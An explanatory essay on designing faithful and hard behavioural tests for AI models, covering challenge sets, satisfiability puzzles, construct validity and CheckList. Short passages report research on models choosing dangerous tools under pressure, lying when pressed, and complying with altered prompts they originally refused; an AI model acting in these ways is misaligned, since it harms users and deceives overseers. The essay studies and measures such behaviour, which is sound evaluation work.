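# Behavioural testing of AI models with constructed challenge tasks: how to make the tests faithful and hard

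## What behavioural testing is, and why tests must be faithful and hard

Behavioural testing evaluates an AI model from its inputs and outputs alone. The tester gives the model a problem, compares its answer with the correct one and draws a conclusion about what the model can do, without looking at the code, the training data or the numbers inside the network. Software engineers call this black-box testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied its principles to language models. The method is appealing partly because many models are commercial products that outsiders can query but cannot inspect. A tester can also put the same questions to two models that different companies built in different ways, and compare the answers directly.

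Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, distinguish behavioural testing from three other ways of studying a model. Interpretability research looks at its internal representations, formal verification proves that it has some property under stated assumptions, and plain benchmarking compares its scores on fixed tasks with those of other systems. A score can hide how a system achieved it. Cherep and colleagues give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. An observer who sees only the discount will rate them equally. To tell them apart from the outside, the observer has to put them in a situation where the two approaches lead to different results, which may take a long time to arise on its own.

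Test items can be made up or taken from ordinary text, and Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, compare the two approaches. With constructed sentences, a tester can go through every type of noun phrase from the simplest upwards, combine grammatical difficulties in a controlled way, and keep the vocabulary small so that an unknown word does not spoil the result. The tester can also include deliberate mistakes, such as "those heavy book", to check whether a system wrongly accepts them. When a system fails on a long newspaper sentence, the cause may be hard to isolate. However, some constructed sentences may never occur in ordinary text, and Balkan and colleagues regarded the two approaches as complementary. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, similarly point out that text collections follow the natural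 frequencies of a language, so they measure the average case well but can miss a wide range of phenomena. A constructed collection is now usually called a challenge set.

### From test suites to generated puzzles

In the 1990s linguists called such collections test suites. The largest general-purpose ones of the time came from TSNLP, a project funded by the European Commission that ran from December 1993 to March 1996. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues report in *TSNLP* some 5,000 items for each of English, French and German. About two thirds of the English items were deliberately ungrammatical. The linguists made these by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words in correct sentences, so that "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". When Aerospatiale, the project's industrial partner, ran the French items through a commercial grammar checker, the results showed the checker's specific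 strengths and weaknesses more than its overall quality. It did well on agreement, could not handle complementation (the objects and clauses that a verb or adjective requires), and often failed to flag faulty sentences.

Test suites then went out of fashion for a couple of decades. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale statistical evaluation pushed them aside. They came back as neural networks were taking over machine translation. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 English sentences, each testing one point where French grammar differs from English. In "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the French verb has to agree with "calls", not "mother". Three bilingual speakers judged whether each translation handled its point correctly. The paper compared the results with BLEU, an automatic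 score that measures overlap with a reference translation. Two older systems that were 2.3 BLEU points apart differed by only 1 percentage point on the challenge set. A neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points above the better of them but 21 percentage points higher on the challenge set, so BLEU reflected almost none of the improvement.

In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues turned the practice into CheckList, a general method and tool for writing such tests across language tasks. Since then, programs have taken over much of the test writing. These programs, called generators, produce new problems with chosen properties, such as size. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators with adjustable complexity, covering algebra, logic, graph theory and common games. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists several more recent collections, including ZebraLogic,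 whose generator controls difficulty, and Enigmata, which spans 36 families of puzzles.

Constructed tests are also used for safety. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that would make models behave contrary to their developers' published claims about safe behaviour. The two models they tested refused more than 95% of the original benchmark prompts. The researchers then ran 1,836 altered versions on both models and found 312 candidate cases in which a model refused the original prompt but complied with the altered version. They checked each candidate by hand before counting it as a counterexample.

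A program can mark generated puzzles, which gives them a large advantage over translation. Balkan and colleagues had already noticed that a sentence has no single correct French version, so somebody has to judge the translation, and the judging is partly subjective. For a logic puzzle, a trusted procedure can supply the correct answer. Testers call such a procedure an oracle, a term from software testing.

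### The two demands

A tester who writes the test items also determines what passing means, and can easily get this wrong. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2022) studies whether language models can reason with rules written in English, and gives two conditions for such studies. First, black-box testing needs "reliable data that faithfully captures the full target problem space". Second, showing that a model can learn an algorithmic skill requires showing that it can solve the hardest instances of the problem.

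An instance is one concrete problem, and the problem space is the set of all instances the skill is supposed to cover. For addition, "3 + 4" is an instance, and the problem space contains every sum of whole numbers, including sums of forty-digit numbers with a carry in each column.

A little arithmetic explains the insistence on hard instances. Take a test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. Suppose that 900 of them are easy and that the model gets all of these right by some crude method. On the other 100 it has nothing to go on and guesses, which gives it about 50 more. Its expected score is

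0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

or 95%, and it does not have the skill. A model with the complete skill would score 100%. One that could really solve half of the hard questions, and guessed the rest, would come out at 97.5%. So the whole distance from no skill to full skill fits into the last five points of the scale, where a reader will probably put any shortfall down to carelessness. On the 100 hard questions alone, the same three models would score 50%, 100% and 75%.

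For example, one model that Richardson and Sabharwal examined scored 98.7% on RuleTaker, a well-known set of reasoning problems in English, but 59.6% on a harder set in the same style, where guessing would score 50%.

Not every test has to be hard. Isabelle and colleagues thought that randomly chosen text remained necessary for predicting how a translation system would do on new text. A company that wants to know how often a system will garble its letters should test it on letters. Belinkov and Glass likewise caution that whether one should expect a system to do well on specially chosen cases may depend on one's goals. The hardest instances are needed to test the claim that a model has learned a general method. An algorithm for addition, for example, works on every sum, so a pupil who gets the right answer only when there is nothing to carry has not learned it. Someone who claims only that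 a model adds small numbers reliably can leave out forty-digit sums.

A test can be hard without being faithful. Its instances may all come from a small part of the problem space, or they may contain a clue that gives the answer away. A shortcut is a surface feature that lets a model answer correctly without the skill under test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be distinguishing fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell.

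"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. On pictures with the original layout, a rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule based on counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) all give the right answers, so testing on more such pictures would not show which rule the network had learned. To find out, the tester needs pictures for which the rules give different answers.

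A model may also fail a test of an ability it has. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they had never heard of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on animals, that an ability may be present even when a test fails to detect it. This matters more for hard instances because they are often also long, and a model may fail because of the length.

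### Satisfiability

Sets of if-then rules make good material for a test that has to be both faithful and hard. The following three come from Richardson and Sabharwal:

1. If carrot and not steak then apples.
2. If apples and grapes then no carrots.
3. If no carrots and no steak then not apples.

They suggest reading such rules as a cooking recipe: if you have carrots and no steak, then you need apples. The rules are in clipped English because some of the models they tested could take in only a limited amount of text, and full sentences would have pushed the larger puzzles over the limit without changing the logic.

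Each food is either in the recipe or out of it. A set of rules is satisfiable if some choice of foods obeys all of them at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. These three rules are satisfiable because a recipe with only grapes obeys them all. The first two rules do not apply to it, and it contains no apples, which the third rule forbids.

In logical form, C stands for carrots, S for steak, A for apples and G for grapes, while ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A rule of the form "if P and Q then R" is broken only when P and Q are true and R is false, so it is equivalent to "not P, or not Q, or R".

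| Rule | Logical form | The only way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| If carrot and not steak then apples | ¬C ∨ S ∨ A | carrots, no steak, no apples |
| If apples and grapes then no carrots | ¬A ∨ ¬G ∨ ¬C | apples, grapes and carrots |
| If no carrots and no steak then not apples | C ∨ S ∨ ¬A | apples, no carrots, no steak |

Four foods allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 recipes. Each rule leaves one food free, so it excludes two recipes. No two rules exclude the same recipe, so ten remain.

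Logicians call each letter, with or without its "not", a literal. A clause is a row of literals joined by "or". The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters makes every clause true. Each clause has exactly three literals in 3-SAT, as here, and two in 2-SAT.

When one literal in a two-literal clause is false, the other must be true, and a program can follow the consequences from clause to clause. With three literals, one false literal still leaves a choice. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) explains that algorithms can solve any 2-SAT problem quickly, whereas 3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on every 3-SAT instance, and that finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 foods allow about a million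 recipes and 50 allow more than a million billion. Many individual 3-SAT instances are still easy, so a tester cannot get a hard test just by choosing a hard type of problem.

Most people who reason with rules want to know what follows from them, and that question reduces to satisfiability. A statement follows from a set of rules (logicians say that the rules entail it) when the rules cannot all hold while the statement is false. We can check this by adding the opposite of the statement to the rules and testing whether the enlarged set is satisfiable. Suppose the recipe has carrots and no steak, and we want to know whether it follows that it has no grapes. We add grapes and look for a contradiction. By the first rule, the recipe must have apples. By the second, a recipe with apples and grapes has no carrots, but this one has carrots. The enlarged set is unsatisfiable, so it follows that the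 recipe has no grapes.

Adding the statement itself, instead of its opposite, shows whether the rules contradict it. If the rules are satisfiable with the statement added and also with its opposite added, they don't determine whether the statement is true. For example, if we know only that the recipe has carrots, we can't tell whether it has grapes, because carrots, steak and grapes together break no rule, and neither do carrots and apples without grapes. Two satisfiability checks are therefore enough to answer any question of this kind. Richardson and Sabharwal give the example of a theory in which Alan is rough and all rough people are green. Adding "Alan is not green" makes the theory unsatisfiable, which proves that he is green.

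Both of these inferences are easy because each step forces the next, and a program can follow such a chain in time proportional to the length of the problem. Without the starting facts about carrots and steak, the three rules don't force any value, so a program has to try one, follow its consequences, and go back and try the other if it reaches a contradiction. In hard instances it has to go back many times.

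Testers can use existing solver programs as the oracle. Zhang and colleagues used one called MiniSat to label every formula in their study. An oracle can also expose mistakes in an existing test. When Richardson and Sabharwal compared RuleTaker's official labels with the output of their own solver-based program, they found that about 1% of the labels were wrong. The puzzles also have practical uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that shift rosters, timetables, packing problems and network configurations can all be written as satisfiability problems.

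An exact oracle does not prevent shortcuts, however. The more rules a puzzle has for a given number of foods, the less likely it is that any recipe obeys them all, so a model could often answer correctly just by estimating the ratio of rules to foods. An even simpler shortcut is to give the same answer every time. Zhang and colleagues found models that scored well by the usual measures even though they tended to call every formula satisfiable.

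## Stating the claim and mapping the problems it covers

A tester who runs a model on rule puzzles usually wants to conclude that the model has a skill, that it lacks the skill, or that it never behaves in a certain way. Each conclusion needs different puzzles, so the tester has to decide which claim to test before writing any.

The claim that a model can decide whether a set of rules is satisfiable covers every set of rules in the problem space. One kind of puzzle on which the model reliably fails would refute it, so the tester should look among the hardest instances, where failure is most likely. Richardson and Sabharwal trained the language model T5 on puzzles with 5 to 12 foods, and it got 93.4% of new puzzles of those sizes right. On puzzles with 50 foods, it got 59.1% of the easy ones and 51.8% of the hard ones right, where guessing would score about 50%. A tester who had stopped at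 12 foods could easily have concluded that T5 had learned a general method.

The claim also needs an upper limit on puzzle size that a tester can check, such as "up to 50 foods". Without a limit, the claim would be false of every system, because even the best solver programs cannot finish some large puzzles in a reasonable time.

Failure on hard puzzles does not show that a model lacks a skill altogether, since the same T5 model got 98.0% of the five-food puzzles right. To show that, the tester needs failures on easy instances and some assurance that the model was doing its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failure is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing unless the tester has given the model good prompts, suitable tools and enough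 time to think, which testers call elicitation.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, relies on this reasoning in its *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers' safety policies. Under the template, stricter measures apply once a developer's models exceed certain scores on simple benchmarks. METR sets those scores low on purpose, because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to risky capabilities. It also tells evaluators to try several set-ups when they test a model as an agent, so that they do not underestimate it.

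OpenAI's case for o3, a model from 2025, was weaker. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises the company for concluding that o3 did not have dangerous biological capabilities. The model did well on one of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. It may have lacked some further ability that an attacker would need, but tests it passed can't show that.

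Academic papers often make a related mistake by testing a weak model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models well behind the best one available at the time. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" rather than particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions were wrong.

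A claim that a model never does something covers every circumstance in which people might use the model, so the tester should pick the circumstances most likely to provoke the behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often models choose to use dangerous tools available to them. In standard tests, o3 did so 2.2% of the time and o4-mini 7.8%. When the researchers put models with such low rates under pressure and removed the obvious signs of risk, the figure rose to as much as 59.3%.

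The MASK test applies the same idea to lying. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the tester takes statements that the model affirms when asked neutrally, adds instructions that press it to assert the opposite, and counts the lies. The neutral question helps distinguish lies from mistakes. One clear lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, but no number of honest answers can rule out a small rate of lying. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot.

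### From a skill to a list of dimensions

Once the claim is fixed, the tester needs a description of the problem space that is precise enough to sample from. This means listing the ways in which instances can differ, deciding which of these differences are part of the skill, and choosing how much of each to cover. For the claim "the model decides whether a set of if-then rules can all hold, for up to 50 foods", the description might look like this:

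| Dimension | Part of the skill? | Possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of foods (variables) | Yes | 5, 10, 20 and 50 |
| Rules per food | Yes | Few, medium and many |
| Rule length | Yes | Two-term and three-term rules |
| Wording | No, if the claim is about logic | Several phrasings, with names and order shuffled |
| Irrelevant rules | Depends on the claim | Present in half the puzzles |
| Balance of answers | No | Half satisfiable at every setting |

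Rule length is easy to overlook. Puzzles made only of two-term rules are always easy for a program, so they could not support the claim. Richardson and Sabharwal's generator lets a tester set the proportion of two-term and three-term rules, and so cover both.

Whether a task's wording is incidental depends on what the tester wants to claim. *SATBench* (2025) presents satisfiability problems as stories that average 555 words. A model that fails on them may have lost track of the story rather than the logic. This doesn't matter if the claim is about reasoning in ordinary prose, but to make a claim about logic alone, the tester should also give the model the rules without the story.

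A change of wording can also change the problem without the tester noticing. Besides the food rules, Richardson and Sabharwal wrote puzzles with sentences such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker". Such a sentence applies to each person in the puzzle, so a short text can describe a problem with as many as 70 variables. A tester who replaced the food rules with these sentences, thinking that only the style differed, would also make the puzzles much larger.

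Names and order are safer to vary. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) took five formulas and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals inside them. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable. The researchers counted each original formula as one unit of evidence, because 15 versions of one formula provide much less evidence about a model than 15 separate formulas.

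Irrelevant rules are harder to classify. In a satisfiable puzzle, the recipe has to obey every rule, so the model cannot ignore any of them. But in an unsatisfiable puzzle, three or four rules may already contradict one another, and the others then make no difference to the answer. Someone who checks a company's regulations for contradictions has to find the few that clash among hundreds. If the claim is about that kind of work, dealing with irrelevant rules is part of the skill, but if it is about logic alone, they mostly make the text longer.

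The balance of answers is a property of the whole collection, and it depends on the number of rules per food. With 10 foods there are 1,024 possible recipes, and each three-term rule excludes one eighth of them. After 20 random rules, the average number of recipes left is

1,024 × (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 71

and after 80 rules it is about 0.02. Nearly every puzzle with 20 rules is therefore satisfiable, and nearly every puzzle with 80 rules is not. A tester could mix equal numbers of the two, get a perfectly balanced collection, and still let a model score close to 100% by counting rules. The answers have to be balanced at each setting separately. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, the formulas come in pairs, each with one that is satisfiable and one that is not, which keeps the answers balanced throughout.

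To balance the puzzles at each setting, the tester has to construct some that random sampling would almost never produce. In SATBench, the average puzzle has 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses. With so few clauses per variable, random three-term rules almost never conflict, so the tester has to build a contradiction into any unsatisfiable puzzle. That contradiction will involve only some of the foods, and the remaining rules will be irrelevant. The tester has changed one dimension by correcting another, and should at least record the change.

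The last decision is how many puzzles of each kind to include. Four sizes, three densities of rules, two rule lengths and two answers make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and 20 puzzles in each would make 960. Suppose the hardest puzzles are the three-term ones with 50 foods and a medium number of rules. These make up two of the 48 combinations, or 40 puzzles. A model that guessed on all 40 and solved the rest would still score about 98%. Covering the combinations evenly makes the test more faithful, but the tester has to report the hard combinations separately or add more puzzles to them.

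### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this problem since at least the 1950s, because nobody can measure intelligence or openness to experience directly. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question.

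Construct validity has several parts. Face validity means that the test looks reasonable, as a set of rule puzzles does for a claim about rules. Content validity means that the items cover every important part of the construct, which the table above is meant to ensure. Ecological validity means that the test resembles real settings, where rules about shift rosters are more common than rules about carrots. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with the outcome of interest. If a hospital uses puzzle scores to choose a model for its rosters, models with higher scores should produce better rosters.

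The remaining two parts are convergent validity, which requires puzzle scores to correlate with scores on other satisfiability tests, and discriminant validity, which requires them to correlate much less with scores on, say, geography questions.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes two ways a test's content can be wrong. A test underrepresents the construct if it leaves out a relevant part, such as three-term rules, and overrepresents it if it also measures something unrelated, such as how well the model handles long stories.

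Freiesleben also compares three philosophical accounts of validity. On the causal account, the ability must exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. On the inferential account, the evidence must support the conclusions people draw from the score. On the account he prefers, an ability gets its meaning from its place in a network of other abilities, and a test is valid if its scores correlate with other scores as the network predicts. He thinks the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He also thinks the inferential account does too little to clarify what reasoning is.

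Freiesleben suggests that researchers start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a number sequence and should correlate with working memory. They would map these abilities, tasks and links as a network, write tests for each task, and then check whether the results correlate as the theory predicts. If they don't, it may be hard to tell whether the tests or the theory is wrong, but he would usually suspect the tests first.

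Satisfiability avoids part of this difficulty because it has an exact mathematical definition, so a tester can say what a correct answer is without a theory of human abilities. The difficulty returns if the tester describes a good score on the puzzles as evidence of "reasoning".

### How 445 benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers handle these questions. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts chose 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

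Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability being measured was a composite of several others.

The sampling was often weak. In 27.0% of cases the designers relied partly on whatever data was easy to get (convenience sampling), and in a further 12.3% they relied on it entirely. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on these questions would not predict how a model does with larger numbers.

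Of the articles, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Articles without such evidence of validity may still describe good benchmarks, but they give readers no reason to think so.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, and choose representative items. They should state the limits of any data they reuse and check whether models have already seen the questions in training. They should use statistics, study models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid. When people disagree about a definition, it can help to say what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. If an ability has several components, designers should measure each one separately.

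GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, is an example. Its creators said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to test logical reasoning. Someone who tests models on satisfiability puzzles might similarly be tempted to treat the results as a measure of "reasoning".

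### An attempt to put numbers on validity

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to establish convergent and discriminant validity with a formal model. He used the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm.

The average correlation between scores on the 19 groups was 0.64. Much of this came from size, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) tend to do better at almost everything. After Kearns removed the estimated effect of size, the average fell to 0.48. Two benchmarks can agree even if they measure different abilities, because large models do well on both. This weakens the common argument that a new reasoning benchmark is valid because it ranks models in much the same order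 as an old one.

Psychologists usually analyse such data by assuming that a few hidden abilities lie behind all the scores. With two abilities, for example, the assumption is

score on a task = a₁ × ability 1 + a₂ × ability 2 + error

where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the task draws on each ability. A program estimates the abilities and the weights from the pattern of correlations. When Kearns did this for the language models, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and it rose with model size. It looked more like a measure of size than an ability.

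Kearns then let each ability depend on size:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

and also allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, levelling off at the top and at the rate of guessing. The common variation now divided mainly into three parts of 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps.

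The evidence for this model is mixed. Including size improved the model on two standard criteria that weigh accuracy against complexity, but worsened the measures of absolute fit. Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a group of questions left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

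All the questions were multiple-choice and came from one benchmark. Kearns looked for abilities in the data instead of testing a theory fixed in advance, and acknowledges that the analysis cannot show that the abilities cause the scores. Many of the models may also be closely related. Two earlier researchers using the same public leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept every model with complete results.

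Kearns disagrees with Freiesleben about where to begin. Models, unlike people, improve predictably with their number of parameters, and Kearns thinks that importing a whole theory of human abilities would distort the theory. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need changing but wants words such as "reasoning" to keep their ordinary meaning. On either view, a tester who cites correlations between benchmarks should first check how much of the correlation is due to model size.

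### Disagreement about the task

Researchers may also disagree about what a task is. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners to rate, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks. Machine translation had the highest average, 5.26. Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another, had the lowest, 3.93, and its individual ratings ranged from 2 to 6. This task is the ordinary-language counterpart of logical entailment, which a satisfiability test can settle exactly.

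Two inference benchmarks illustrate the disagreement. The sentences in SNLI all come from one kind of text. MNLI's creators thought that inference should include many kinds, so they took a high score on SNLI to measure only part of the task. Benchmarks can also change what people take a task to be. Subramonian and colleagues argue that SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, shifted the meaning of "question answering" from searching for information towards reading comprehension. A claim of progress in question answering may therefore refer to different skills before and after SQuAD.

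Participants tended to rate a task's benchmarks higher when they considered the task well defined. This fits the idea that arguments about benchmarks are partly arguments about definitions, but people who find a task vague may simply give lower ratings to everything connected with it. The sample was also small and mostly made up of academics.

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, connect this with a problem in psychology. A researcher who can choose freely among definitions, items and scoring methods is more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, showed by experiment that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. With T5, one tester could report 93% and another 52%, depending on whether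 they counted hard puzzles with 50 foods as part of deciding satisfiability. Both would be right about the puzzles they used, but a reader who saw only the claims "T5 can decide satisfiability" and "T5 cannot" would think them contradictory.

Sugawara and Tsugita want testers to state the conditions under which a claim holds, including the skill, the source of the items, the format and the intended use. They offer a checklist of 16 questions and do not expect everyone to agree on one definition. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes deriving a test's criteria from the claim in explicit steps that other people can check, but cautions that these criteria still need empirical testing. For the rule puzzles, the tester can write down the table of dimensions and the number of puzzles in each combination before running the model, so that nobody can redefine the problem space after seeing the score.

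## Writing test items: templates, edited pairs and generators

Testers use five main methods, often in combination, to produce the items that fill a table of dimensions.

| Method | What the tester controls | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Every word of every item | It is slow, so there are few items and they reflect the writer's habits |
| Filling templates | The sentence pattern and the words that go into it | Many items are nearly the same |
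| Editing existing examples | The one thing that changes | The items stay close to the originals |
| Generating from a formal specification | Size, structure and the correct answer | The wording may not match the specification |
| Asking a language model | The instructions | Items may be wrong, repetitive or too easy |

Isabelle and colleagues, for example, wrote their 108 translation sentences by hand. The weakness of this method is limited coverage. A model may handle "didn't like" and fail on "can't say I liked", and someone who writes five sentences about negation may easily miss the difference.

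### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to help testers decide which test items to write and then write many of them quickly. The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability and a column for each of three types of test, then tries to fill every cell where the combination makes sense. Capabilities include vocabulary, negation, coping with typos, recognising names, fairness, understanding the order of events, and working out who did what to whom. The following examples are for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

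- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. For example, a model should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment.
- In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make it more positive.

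Invariance and directional tests usually need no correct answers, so a tester can run them on thousands of unlabelled real tweets. But the tester also needs items with known answers, because a model that calls every tweet neutral would pass both of the examples above.

All three types work for rule puzzles. For a minimum functionality test, the tester can ask whether "If carrots then apples" and "If carrots then no apples" can both hold in a recipe with carrots. For an invariance test, the tester can replace carrots with onions throughout a puzzle. For a directional test, the tester can add a rule to a set that the model has called unsatisfiable. The model should still call the set unsatisfiable, because an extra rule may exclude recipes but never allow new ones.

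To produce many items at once, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap. Three negations, five verbs and twenty things make 300 sentences. CheckList's software also uses a language model to suggest words that fit a gap, and the tester can sort these words into positive, negative and neutral.

In their 2020 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on three commercial sentiment systems and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates in per cent.

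| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changing a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These systems are long out of date, but the results show how much an ordinary benchmark can miss. BERT got 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation right, but failed 84.8% of the test items with the negation at the end. BERT and RoBERTa had also both beaten human accuracy on the usual benchmark for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Yet BERT failed 98.0% of the items that paired questions like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", treating them as duplicates.

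Two user studies examined whether CheckList helps other people find such failures. In the first, the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment system spent about five hours with the method. They already had benchmarks for problems such as negation, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs they had not known about.

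The second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with some experience in language processing had two hours to test BERT on the duplicate-question task. Those without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and those given the templates as well wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs. Most of the improvement in bugs found therefore came with the list. Each group had only six people, so the difference between the last two groups may be chance. Templates mainly increased the number of items per test, from 5 to 198.

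Those 198 items are worth much less than 198 independent ones, just as 15 reshuffled versions of one formula do not count as 15 formulas. The choice of templates also matters a great deal. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021), five people working independently from the same guidelines wrote templates to test a model that detects offensive content. Each wrote 18 to 25 templates, at five to seven an hour. The model failed on 38% of the items from one writer and 20% of those from another. One writer wrote no templates on unsafe content, such as requests for illegal drugs, although the guidelines covered it.

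Bhatt and colleagues also retrained the model on items from one writer's templates at a time. In every case, its failure rate on new items from the same templates fell to 4% or less. On the other writers' templates, it fell by 0.2 to 22.6 percentage points. The model had learned something general, but a tester who looked only at new items from the same templates would have thought the problem almost solved.

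### Why a hard test needs easy items

Minimum functionality tests are deliberately easy, which seems to conflict with the demand for the hardest instances. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that many challenge sets focus on extreme cases and so miss severe failures in basic ones. They also consider simple items particularly useful for catching models that use shortcuts to handle complicated inputs.

Success on easy puzzles is weak evidence of a general method, as T5's results on puzzles with few foods showed, but failure on them is much stronger evidence of a problem, because long text or extensive search can't explain it. Easy puzzles also help explain results on hard ones. If a model does well on puzzles with 50 foods but fails to detect that "carrots" contradicts "no carrots", it is probably using a shortcut. If it fails on both, it may have misunderstood the question. A tester therefore needs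 both easy and hard items, scored separately.

### Contrast sets

A tester can make small changes to existing items instead of writing new ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts edit test examples just enough to change the correct answer. They call the resulting group of similar examples a contrast set. One original example pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false.

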